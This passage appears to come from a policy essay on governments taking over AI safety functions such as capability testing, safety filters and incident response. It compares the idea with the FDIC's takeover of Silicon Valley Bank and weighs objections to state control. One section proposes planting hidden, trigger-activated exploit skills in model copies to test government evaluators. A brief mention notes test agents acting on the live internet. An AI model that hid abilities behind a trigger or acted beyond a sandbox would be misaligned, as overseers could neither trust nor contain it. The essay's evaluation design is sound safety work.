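| Protection of model weights | Supervise it, and warn of threats | A list of every copy, records of who has opened them | Security engineers and intelligence officers |
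| Incident response | Order the model stopped, while the developer repairs it | Immediate alerts, a tested way to shut the model down | Duty officers who understand the system |
| Release decision | Perform it | Full test results, details of the safeguards | A few officials with technical and legal advisers |

Capability tests are among the easiest controls to transfer because they happen before customers depend on the model, so the release can wait if the state's testers have problems. Deciding whether to release a model takes even fewer people, but officials need good test results to decide well.

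Safeguards are much harder to take over. A filter that reads only requests and answers can be separate from the model, so a state could build one in advance and run it on a copy of the traffic to see what it would have blocked. It would probably be worse than the developer's filter, which engineers adjust for one model and its users. If it wrongly blocked 1% of 10 million harmless requests a day, it would make 100,000 mistakes. If one in 100 of those led to a complaint, and each complaint took five minutes to handle, the complaints alone would take 83 hours a day, or about ten people's work. The state would also have to keep trying to get round its own filter to find weaknesses. Anthropic says that its staff and outside testers spent thousands of hours looking for ways round Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

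To monitor AI use, a state needs records that companies may not keep for long. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks. Investigators who arrived six weeks after an attack began might find the first conversations deleted, unless the company had saved them.

The state can help protect a model's weights but could hardly take over the job while the company still runs the model, since the company's servers need the weights to answer every request. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that, without their own government's help, developers may be unable to stop determined foreign governments from stealing weights. For example, intelligence officers could warn a developer about a planned theft, and the developer's engineers could tighten security.

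Incident response depends on how quickly the government learns of an incident. For a government-run AI project, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. A government that oversees private developers could use a similar channel, but company employees would have to send the warnings. They would need to know what to report and have legal protection for reporting it.

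### How regulators kept Silicon Valley Bank running

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits at US banks and has handled the failure of insured banks since 1933. It requires large banks to write resolution plans, which explain how the FDIC could sell them or wind them up. When a bank fails, the authority that closes it appoints the FDIC as receiver, which puts the FDIC in control of the bank's property and debts. The FDIC can sell the bank immediately, or it can create a temporary "bridge bank" that takes over the deposits and serves customers for up to five years while the FDIC looks for a buyer.

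Silicon Valley Bank had $209 billion in assets and many customers in the technology industry. In March 2023, customers rushed to withdraw their money, at a million dollars a second on the first day of the run, according to the transcript of the FDIC's *Systemic Resolution Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023). The FDIC learned on Thursday 9 March that the bank might fail, and California closed it the next day. The FDIC's planning had allowed about 90 days for the last stage of preparation alone, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024).

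The bridge bank opened on Monday 13 March, and depositors had full access to their money, S&P Global reported. On 26 March, First Citizens agreed to buy about $72 billion of the bridge bank's assets at a discount of $16.5 billion, while about $90 billion stayed in receivership (National Law Review's *Silicon Valley Bank Failure, Receivership and Sale*). The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion (PYMNTS's *SVB’s Collapse Cost $16 Billion, and Fed’s Watchdog Wants to Know Why*).

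The FDIC could act within a weekend because it already had the legal power, a fund to draw on and template documents for setting up a bridge bank. It had also spent years recruiting a standby pool of experienced bankers. One of them, Tim Mayopoulos, agreed to run the bridge bank at very short notice. He told the FDIC's advisers that he might have refused if he had not known its staff for years.

Other preparations were incomplete. Silicon Valley Bank had filed its first resolution plan only in December 2022, and the FDIC was still reviewing it. The FDIC division that supplied much of the staff for the takeover first got access to the plan on 9 March. The branch that plans such takeovers had 28 of its 97 positions vacant. The FDIC also needed up to 15 directors for three possible bridge banks and had to use its own executives.

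The bank's employees filled many of these gaps. The FDIC dismissed the chief executive and the finance chief but kept the rest of the leadership and used the bank's own computer systems. Mayopoulos said he could not have opened the bridge bank without the remaining executives, because nobody else understood its products and technology well enough to prevent a serious breakdown. The FDIC therefore had replacement-control capacity only in a limited sense. It could replace the people in charge and guarantee the deposits, but it could not have run the bank with its own staff.

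Bridge banks also have critics inside the FDIC. In *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*, its acting chairman, Travis Hill (2025), compared them to melting ice cubes because they lose customers and value while the government looks for a buyer. He would rather sell a failed bank over the weekend, with the FDIC still able to run it briefly if no buyer appears.

### What AI lacks

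Officials in the United States, the EU and China currently have no legal counterpart to the FDIC's power to appoint a new manager, and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would provide for backups, has not passed. Even basic planning is at an early stage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists a suitable emergency response plan for AI projects and governments among its open research questions.

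The FDIC can also apply what it learns from one bank to the next. It had practised on small banks for many years, and large ones, though more complicated, still take deposits and make loans. But each AI developer builds its own filters and monitoring tools, so officials who had learned to run Anthropic's might struggle with OpenAI's.

Another difference is that money can repair most of the damage when a bank fails. The government protected every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank, including those with more than the insured amount. But once a model has given someone instructions for a weapon, money can't undo it. A broken filter may also go unnoticed until somebody uses what it let through, whereas a bank run is hard to miss.

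A handover is easier to rehearse in AI than in banking because the state can practice on copies of the system. The FDIC could not run a second Silicon Valley Bank to see whether its staff could do the job. A government could run its own tests or filter alongside the developer's for months without affecting customers.

### Transferring cyber testing in stages

Testing models for cyber capabilities before release is a sensible function to transfer first, because governments already employ people who break into computer networks and a mistake in a rehearsal need not affect customers. The numbers in the plan below are proposals, since no government has published a standard for when it is ready to take over AI testing.

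The government starts with an inventory of every cyber test that the developer runs. For each test, it records the tools, the computing power, the time it takes, who runs it and which results have changed a release. It also asks engineers what they know but may never have written down, such as which tasks a model can cheat on. The inventory will go out of date quickly. Hill has argued that, for banks, a list of key employees in a plan is less useful than the ability to produce a correct one on the day the bank fails. Inspectors could therefore ask a developer for an up-to-date inventory without warning.

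The next stage is to secure access rights. The agency needs the model at least 30 days before release, with and without safeguards, along with the developer's raw results and permission to question its engineers. These rights should survive a dispute between the company and another part of the government. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in a dispute over the limits on its models, which barred the Defense Department from using Anthropic's products. An agency that borrowed its hackers from the military could lose half its team in a similar dispute.

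The agency and the developer then test every release in parallel for a year. Each records its findings before seeing the other's, so neither can copy. The developer must keep testing as thoroughly as before, because a second tester helps less if the first becomes less careful.

Testing a year of real releases may still reveal little about the agency's skill. If none of the models has a dangerous ability that is hard to find, a good tester and a poor one will report the same thing. The readiness test therefore needs models with known abilities. An independent laboratory could train 20 copies of a model to exploit particular kinds of software flaw, and train some of them to hide the skill unless a request contains a secret phrase. It would mix these with 20 ordinary copies and give all 40 to both teams.

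| What the agency must show | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| It finds hidden abilities | At least 18 of the 20, and no fewer than the developer's team |
| It does not raise false alarms | At most two of the 20 ordinary copies flagged |
| It is fast enough | Two real models tested at once, both within 20 working days |
| It can work alone | One full test without help from the developer's engineers |
| It can contain a model | No unapproved action outside the test network, and a complete stop within five minutes in a surprise drill |
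| It can lose staff | One full test on time with a third of the team, chosen at random, absent |

An agency that can find 95% of such abilities has about a 92% chance of scoring at least 18, while one that finds 70% has only about a 4% chance. An agency that finds 90% would fail about one time in three, so it should get a second attempt with new models. A second attempt would raise the 70% agency's chance of passing to only about 7%. Even a perfect score would not show that an agency can find abilities nobody has thought of yet, because the laboratory cannot plant those.

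The containment drill matters because UK AISI's own cyber test went wrong in July 2026, when agents in the test acted on the live internet. An agency that is excellent at finding dangerous abilities could still cause an incident while looking for them.

The agency would take over testing once it passed the readiness test. Congress gave the TSA a fixed date for taking over airport screening, and the TSA met it at great expense. For AI, a law could instead fix the date of the readiness test and require the agency to publish its score. That would press the agency to prepare without forcing it to take over before it was ready. After the handover, officials would rely on the agency's results to judge releases. The developer would keep a small testing team for at least another year and share any new tests with the agency.

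The law should also set conditions for returning the function. The agency could repeat the readiness test every year, and return to parallel running if it failed, missed two deadlines in a row or lost a third of its specialists. It would then share the work with the developer or a private verifier until it passed again. A developer that lost the function because of a bad test result could regain it by passing the same test.

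The FDIC's recent history shows why one pass is not enough. Its Division of Resolutions and Receiverships shrank by 22% in 2025, and 28% of the remaining staff could retire the following year, according to American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns* (2026). The division responsible for the largest banks lost more than 20% of its staff. These cuts came less than three years after Silicon Valley Bank failed.

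### A sudden takeover after an incident

Suppose attackers use a popular model to break into hospital computer systems, and the government no longer trusts the developer to repair the model's filter. The government has no time for a year of parallel running. It can switch the model off, move customers to a safer one, or put an official in charge of the filter and rely on the company's engineers to fix it.

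Switching a model off is the quickest option, but it hurts everyone who relies on it. Anthropic said Fable 5 had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people when the June order took it offline. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) advised companies to consider how to keep their businesses running. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which must have reduced the disruption for some customers.

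An older model may be the closest thing AI has to a bridge bank. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic routed some blocked cybersecurity requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. A government could require every developer to keep a tested predecessor ready, with enough computing power to serve essential customers, and to practise switching to it. Switching would not help if the attackers' method also worked on the older model. Hospitals that used the newer model to defend their networks might also find the older one too weak when they needed it most.

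Keeping the newer model running under a state official would raise the problems Mayopoulos met at the bridge bank. The FDIC (2023) announced that suppliers and other firms with contracts were legally required to keep honouring them. Some banks and payroll companies still refused to deal with the bridge bank until the FDIC intervened, and trouble with foreign banks lasted the whole two weeks. A state official at an AI developer would need similar cooperation from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud services also sell access to Claude models. The law could require cloud companies to follow the official's instructions, and the government could write the letter telling them so before any emergency.

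The engineers are the hardest part to transfer, because officials could order the company to cooperate but could not count on its staff to stay. The FDIC offered retention packages to thousands of employees at its two bridge banks, but not to the senior executives. Silicon Valley Bank's executives also waited a long time for protection against lawsuits over work they did on the FDIC's instructions, and most of their wealth had been in the bank's now worthless shares. Mayopoulos doubted that he could have kept the bridge bank going for much longer without solving these problems, and by the end of the two weeks key employees had begun to take other jobs.

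AI engineers would have plenty of other job offers too. If 30 people understand a developer's filter and 5% of those remaining leave each week, about 15 would be left after 13 weeks. Paying each of the 30 a $500,000 bonus to stay would cost $15 million, as much as CAISI's total funding for 2026. A levy on developers could fund these bonuses in advance, much as banks pay for deposit insurance.

An emergency order worded like the one in June, which also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, could lock out some of the engineers the government needs for the repair. A better order would name the official in charge, protect engineers who follow that official's instructions, and remove only the people whose decisions caused the failure.

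Officials would still have to decide whether to believe the engineers, some of whom might want to hide their own mistakes. An agency that already tests models could help, even if it could not write a filter. It could attack the repaired version, compare it with the old one and tell officials whether the repair worked. Without such testers, the government would be in charge but would still rely on the company's word that the repair had worked.

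A developer could also fail by running out of money. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed in August 2026 that the United States consider nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if the market found them financially unviable, according to InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026). A narrower law could provide for a receiver whose only job would be to protect the weights and keep the safeguards running until the company found a buyer or closed its models down. The receiver would need cash from the first day to pay for engineers and computing power. Even the FDIC, with its insurance fund, had to take on $273 billion of borrowing from the Federal Reserve after the three large bank failures of 2023.

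None of these arrangements would help much if thieves had already copied the weights. The thieves could run the model on their own computers without the filter, and neither the developer nor a state official could switch their copy off. The government could then only try to find the copies, warn likely victims and help them repair their systems.

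## What are the objections to state control, and what answers them?

A government that can test, block or run a frontier model can also misuse that power, for example to punish a company it dislikes. Critics on the left and the right raised this and several other objections in 2026. Some apply to any government, while others concern the Trump administration's approach.

### The case for transfer

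Advocates of outside testing first cite the developers' conflict of interest. Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the companies racing to sell models also decide whether those models are safe. Outsiders struggle to check these decisions because private companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector.

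Another argument is that governments know things developers do not. OpenAI's Lehane wrote in July 2026 that federal experts have resources and access to classified systems that state governments lack. But he was mainly explaining why Washington should do the testing instead of California or New York. He argued on principle that OpenAI should not do it alone, because democratic governments should make the critical decisions, "not solely" the companies.

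Classified knowledge helps most with cyberattacks and weapons. It helps less in detecting whether a model deceives its operators, since most of that evidence is in the developer's records. The conflict of interest is a reason for independent testing, but the tester need not be the state. Hatheway herself opposes a review by intelligence officials and industry executives, and would rather fund independent institutes at universities and non-profits.

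### What a developer gains

Large developers would get a single set of rules and predictable dates. Lehane asked for a "consistent and repeatable approach" and warned that a patchwork of state laws would divert money from safety work. A developer could also point to the government's test if something later went wrong. Londoño (2026) asks in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* whether a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable once the government had approved the model.

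State control may also protect the leading companies from competitors. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that these companies can borrow the state's legitimacy and become, or choose, the "trusted partners" who get new models early. One law firm was already advising companies to approach agencies "proactively" to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that smaller and open-source developers fear customers will prefer "government-approved" models from the big companies.

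These benefits are a reason to be careful about letting the leading developers design the regime, but they don't make Lehane's arguments wrong. He also supports independent audits and whistleblower protections, which would put some burden on OpenAI.

### Political favouritism and pressure on speech

Officials can ask a company for something in return for approving a model if the company cannot earn money from it until they do. In *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, written for the free-market James Madison Institute, Loesel (2026) argues that such demands could grow. Officials might first ask for safeguards against cyber weapons, and a later administration might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel cites China, where registration began as a light requirement after release, but regulators then started to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's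 politics.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress worries about favouritism as well as speech. He writes that under secret rules, the administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. It could also hold back a model to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, but Conner notes that Trump has already issued an order against "woke AI".

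The events of June 2026 give this objection some support. When the administration restricted Anthropic's models, it had been fighting the company since February. Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a "war of influence" among people close to the president, including business leaders. But the administration also asked OpenAI to limit a launch, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic after 18 days. Nobody has publicly shown that officials asked either company to change a model's output on politics.

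The best reply is that officials can show favouritism even without a licensing law. Loesel would rely on CAISI's voluntary tests, but those were already running in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls instead. A law could limit what officials may ask for, and a company could go to court if they asked for more. But a company that needs the same officials to approve its next model may decide not to sue them over this one, which weakens the protection.

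### Secret rules and unpublished results

The White House has shown its testing framework only to companies that take part. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that outsiders did not know who the trusted partners were, or whether any foreign government could be one. Even the participating companies may not have learned much, since Nolan's source said the framework covers "state-of-the-art" models that pose a "national-security risk" but defines neither term clearly.

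Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that secrecy defeats the purpose of testing. People trust a second opinion when they can see who gave it and how. Secret testing hides both, so they may suspect cronyism when the government approves a model and revenge when it blocks one. Companies that have not seen the rules may also not volunteer, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

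Freedom of information law has not solved the problem. The non-profit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the AI testing framework in August and sued them on 1 September. It noted in its complaint (Protect Democracy, 2026) that two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Officials who know that a model will be late therefore have information investors would pay for. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

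CAISI stopped publishing its reports, and the pause was supposed to last while officials carried out the June executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The letter from the Office of Senator Ted Budd supports the National Security Agency's role in testing but explains that the public loses reports like CAISI's earlier ones on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which described security flaws in its models so businesses could avoid them.

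The centre still publishes some of its work. In July it published a joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October Scale AI published DualChem, a test of the risks models pose in chemistry, through a partnership with the centre. But in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complains that CAISI no longer publishes findings on propaganda in Chinese models, although the administration's own AI plan told it to study this and publish where appropriate.

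The White House replies that some tests involve national security. An official also said the government need not "broadcast" even unclassified material to everyone, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. Londoño accepts that details useful to attackers should stay secret, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) suggests that Londoño is right. It describes the tests, the scores and their margins of error. It says that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Readers learn how dangerous the model is without learning how to carry out the attack. The government could publish similar summaries for American models, perhaps after the developer has had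 time to fix any flaws.

### Capture by the industry

A regulator is captured when it serves the companies it regulates instead of the public. Just Security notes that the June order told agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentioned no other group. Hatheway doubts CAISI's independence because the center relies on voluntary agreements and calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says that the administration has gutted agencies and is susceptible to influence from outside interests.

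Technology companies seem to have influenced Trump's order. He dropped the first draft after their executives objected, then signed one with a shorter review. The shorter review may be better policy, so this doesn't prove regulatory capture, but people worried about the risks had no comparable access.

Defenders of state testing can answer that developers already control most of the tests, so even a partly captured agency would add a second opinion. That is true only if developers do not cut back their own tests in response.

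Independent institutes would be harder for one company to capture, particularly if their money came from several sources, as Hatheway proposes. But they would still need a law that gives them access to models, and someone in government would have to act on their results.

### Testers who report to the White House

In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, carried by ABC News, relied on two anonymous former officials. Critics told the AP they feared that politics would affect decisions on matters such as bioweapons, and that the White House might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money.

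A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason for bringing CAISSI's leaders closer to the White House, according to a Reuters summary of a report in The Information. Under the plan, three senior CAISSI officials would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already invited both men to help manage the centre.

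The case for putting the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, closer to the White House is stronger than critics allow. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the model offline, but the results had little influence on the decision. CAISI's distance from the White House did not protect it from interference either, since the White House removed its director, Collin Burns, after four days. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a stronger centre whose director would by law be the president's principal adviser on AI risks.

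If the director reports to the president's staff only by informal request, officials could soften a report before anyone outside has seen the original, though nobody has publicly shown that this has happened. A law could give the director a right to advise the president and require the director to send Congress the same findings, which would make any changes easy to spot.

### Delay that helps foreign rivals

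If American companies have to wait for their government while Chinese companies release models freely, China may catch up. Khanna's letter cites estimates that Chinese models are only three to six months behind. The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are Chinese. A UK AISI study, summarised in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), found that the gap in cyber capabilities between closed and open-weight models shrank in 2026.

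Kimi K3 still trails the best American models. UK AISI and CAISI found that it completed their simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models succeeded in six and seven. On a harder test involving 41 flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

A 30-day review would use up between a sixth and a third of a three-to-six-month lead over China. But the loss would not grow with each release, because developers could keep training the next model during each review, and the public would stay 30 days behind. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the models available to the public on any given day would have time horizons about 17% shorter than without the review. This would hinder people who use the models to defend computer systems, but it would not by itself let China overtake.

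The review might not delay a release by the full 30 days, because a developer could finish other work while the government tests. But Nolan reports that officials asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible, which limits how much work would be left to do in that time. A queue is the greater danger, because if AI developers had to wait 43 weeks, as builders in England did in 2025, the delay would be longer than the estimated lead. The objection is therefore weak against a short review that finishes on time, but strong against an understaffed agency with no deadline.

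### One government with the most capable models

Some critics worry more that a government would keep AI models for its own use than that it would block them. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an essay on AI and authoritarian rule, argues that AI can strengthen surveillance, automate violence and leave civil society less able to resist. The essay is about regimes in general, not model testing, but a government with early access to every frontier model would have these tools before its citizens, opponents or allies did.

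Just Security points out that the June order doesn't specify how long trusted partners' early access lasts, so the government and a developer could in theory agree to restrict a model to those partners indefinitely. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the White House already tried to limit access in spring 2026, when it opposed Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations, citing national security and doubts about whether the company had enough computing power.

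One answer is that someone will control access to the best AI models even if the government doesn't. Before the government intervened, a few Anthropic executives decided who could use Mythos, and voters could not remove them. But a government also has police, soldiers and courts, so controlling these models gives it more power over people than a company would gain.

A better answer is to separate testing from use. Testers could work on the developer's servers with accounts that expire, and the law could forbid any agency from using an unreleased model for its own operations. According to Nolan, the framework provides for secure environments and detailed access logs. The logs would help if somebody outside the testing agency read them. The National Security Agency is an awkward choice of tester because it also breaks into foreign networks and could use an unreleased hacking model to do so.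 Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency in charge, partly so that people can see and question its work.

### Which restraint stops which abuse?

Critics have proposed several ways to limit the government's power over models. Each deals with only some of the abuses above.

| Restraint | What it would stop | What it would not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Changing the pass mark for one company | Weak criteria that the industry helped write |
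| Deadlines | Blocking a model by never deciding | A rushed test, or a bad decision made on time |
| Written reasons | Unexplained differences between similar models | Private requests that never become a formal decision |
| Court review | Restrictions that break the law or punish speech | Losses while the company waits, or approvals that are too lenient |
| Fixed terms for directors | Dismissing a director over an unwelcome finding | Appointing a loyal director, or ignoring a good one |
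| Separate funding | Cutting the testers' budget to silence them | Pressure through appointments |
| Congressional override | A long restriction that Congress strongly opposes | Short or secret restrictions |

Some of these restraints work only in combination. Suppose a published rule requires a model's safeguards to block 95% of test attacks. Officials reject one company's model that blocked 96% and approve a friend's that blocked 93%. The rule alone would not expose them, because nobody outside would know the scores. If officials also had to give written reasons that included the scores, the rejected company could take the rule and the reasons to a judge.

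Deadlines can create a new kind of favouritism. If a model may go on sale once the deadline passes, officials can help a friendly company by not finishing its test. Publishing the start and end dates of each test would make this easier to notice.

Fixed terms would have made it harder to remove Burns after four days, provided the law also limited the grounds for dismissal and the courts upheld those limits. A levy could fund the testers, but Congress could still abolish it, as the House tried to do with the audit board's levy in 2025.

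Conner suggests three checks on any legal power the government uses to restrict a model: disclosure, court review and a congressional override. The override is probably the weakest. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has not been able to cancel an executive decision without passing a law, which the president can veto. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 of the 435 votes in the House and 67 of the 100 in the Senate. Congress would also be too slow to lift a short restriction, such as one that lasted 18 days.

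Most of these restraints protect developers from a government that is too strict, but they do much less to protect the public from one that is too lenient. A company has good reason to sue if officials block its model, but not if they approve a dangerous one, and other people may not know that anything is wrong. Publishing test results after release would let outside experts challenge a bad approval, so CAISI's halt to most of its reports is more damaging than it may appear.

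Informal pressure is also hard to control. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, so there was no order for a judge to review. Congress could require officials to put any request to delay or restrict a model in writing and publish it within, say, 30 days. Officials could still break the rule by making a request over the phone, but the company would then have evidence of a violation if it chose to speak up.
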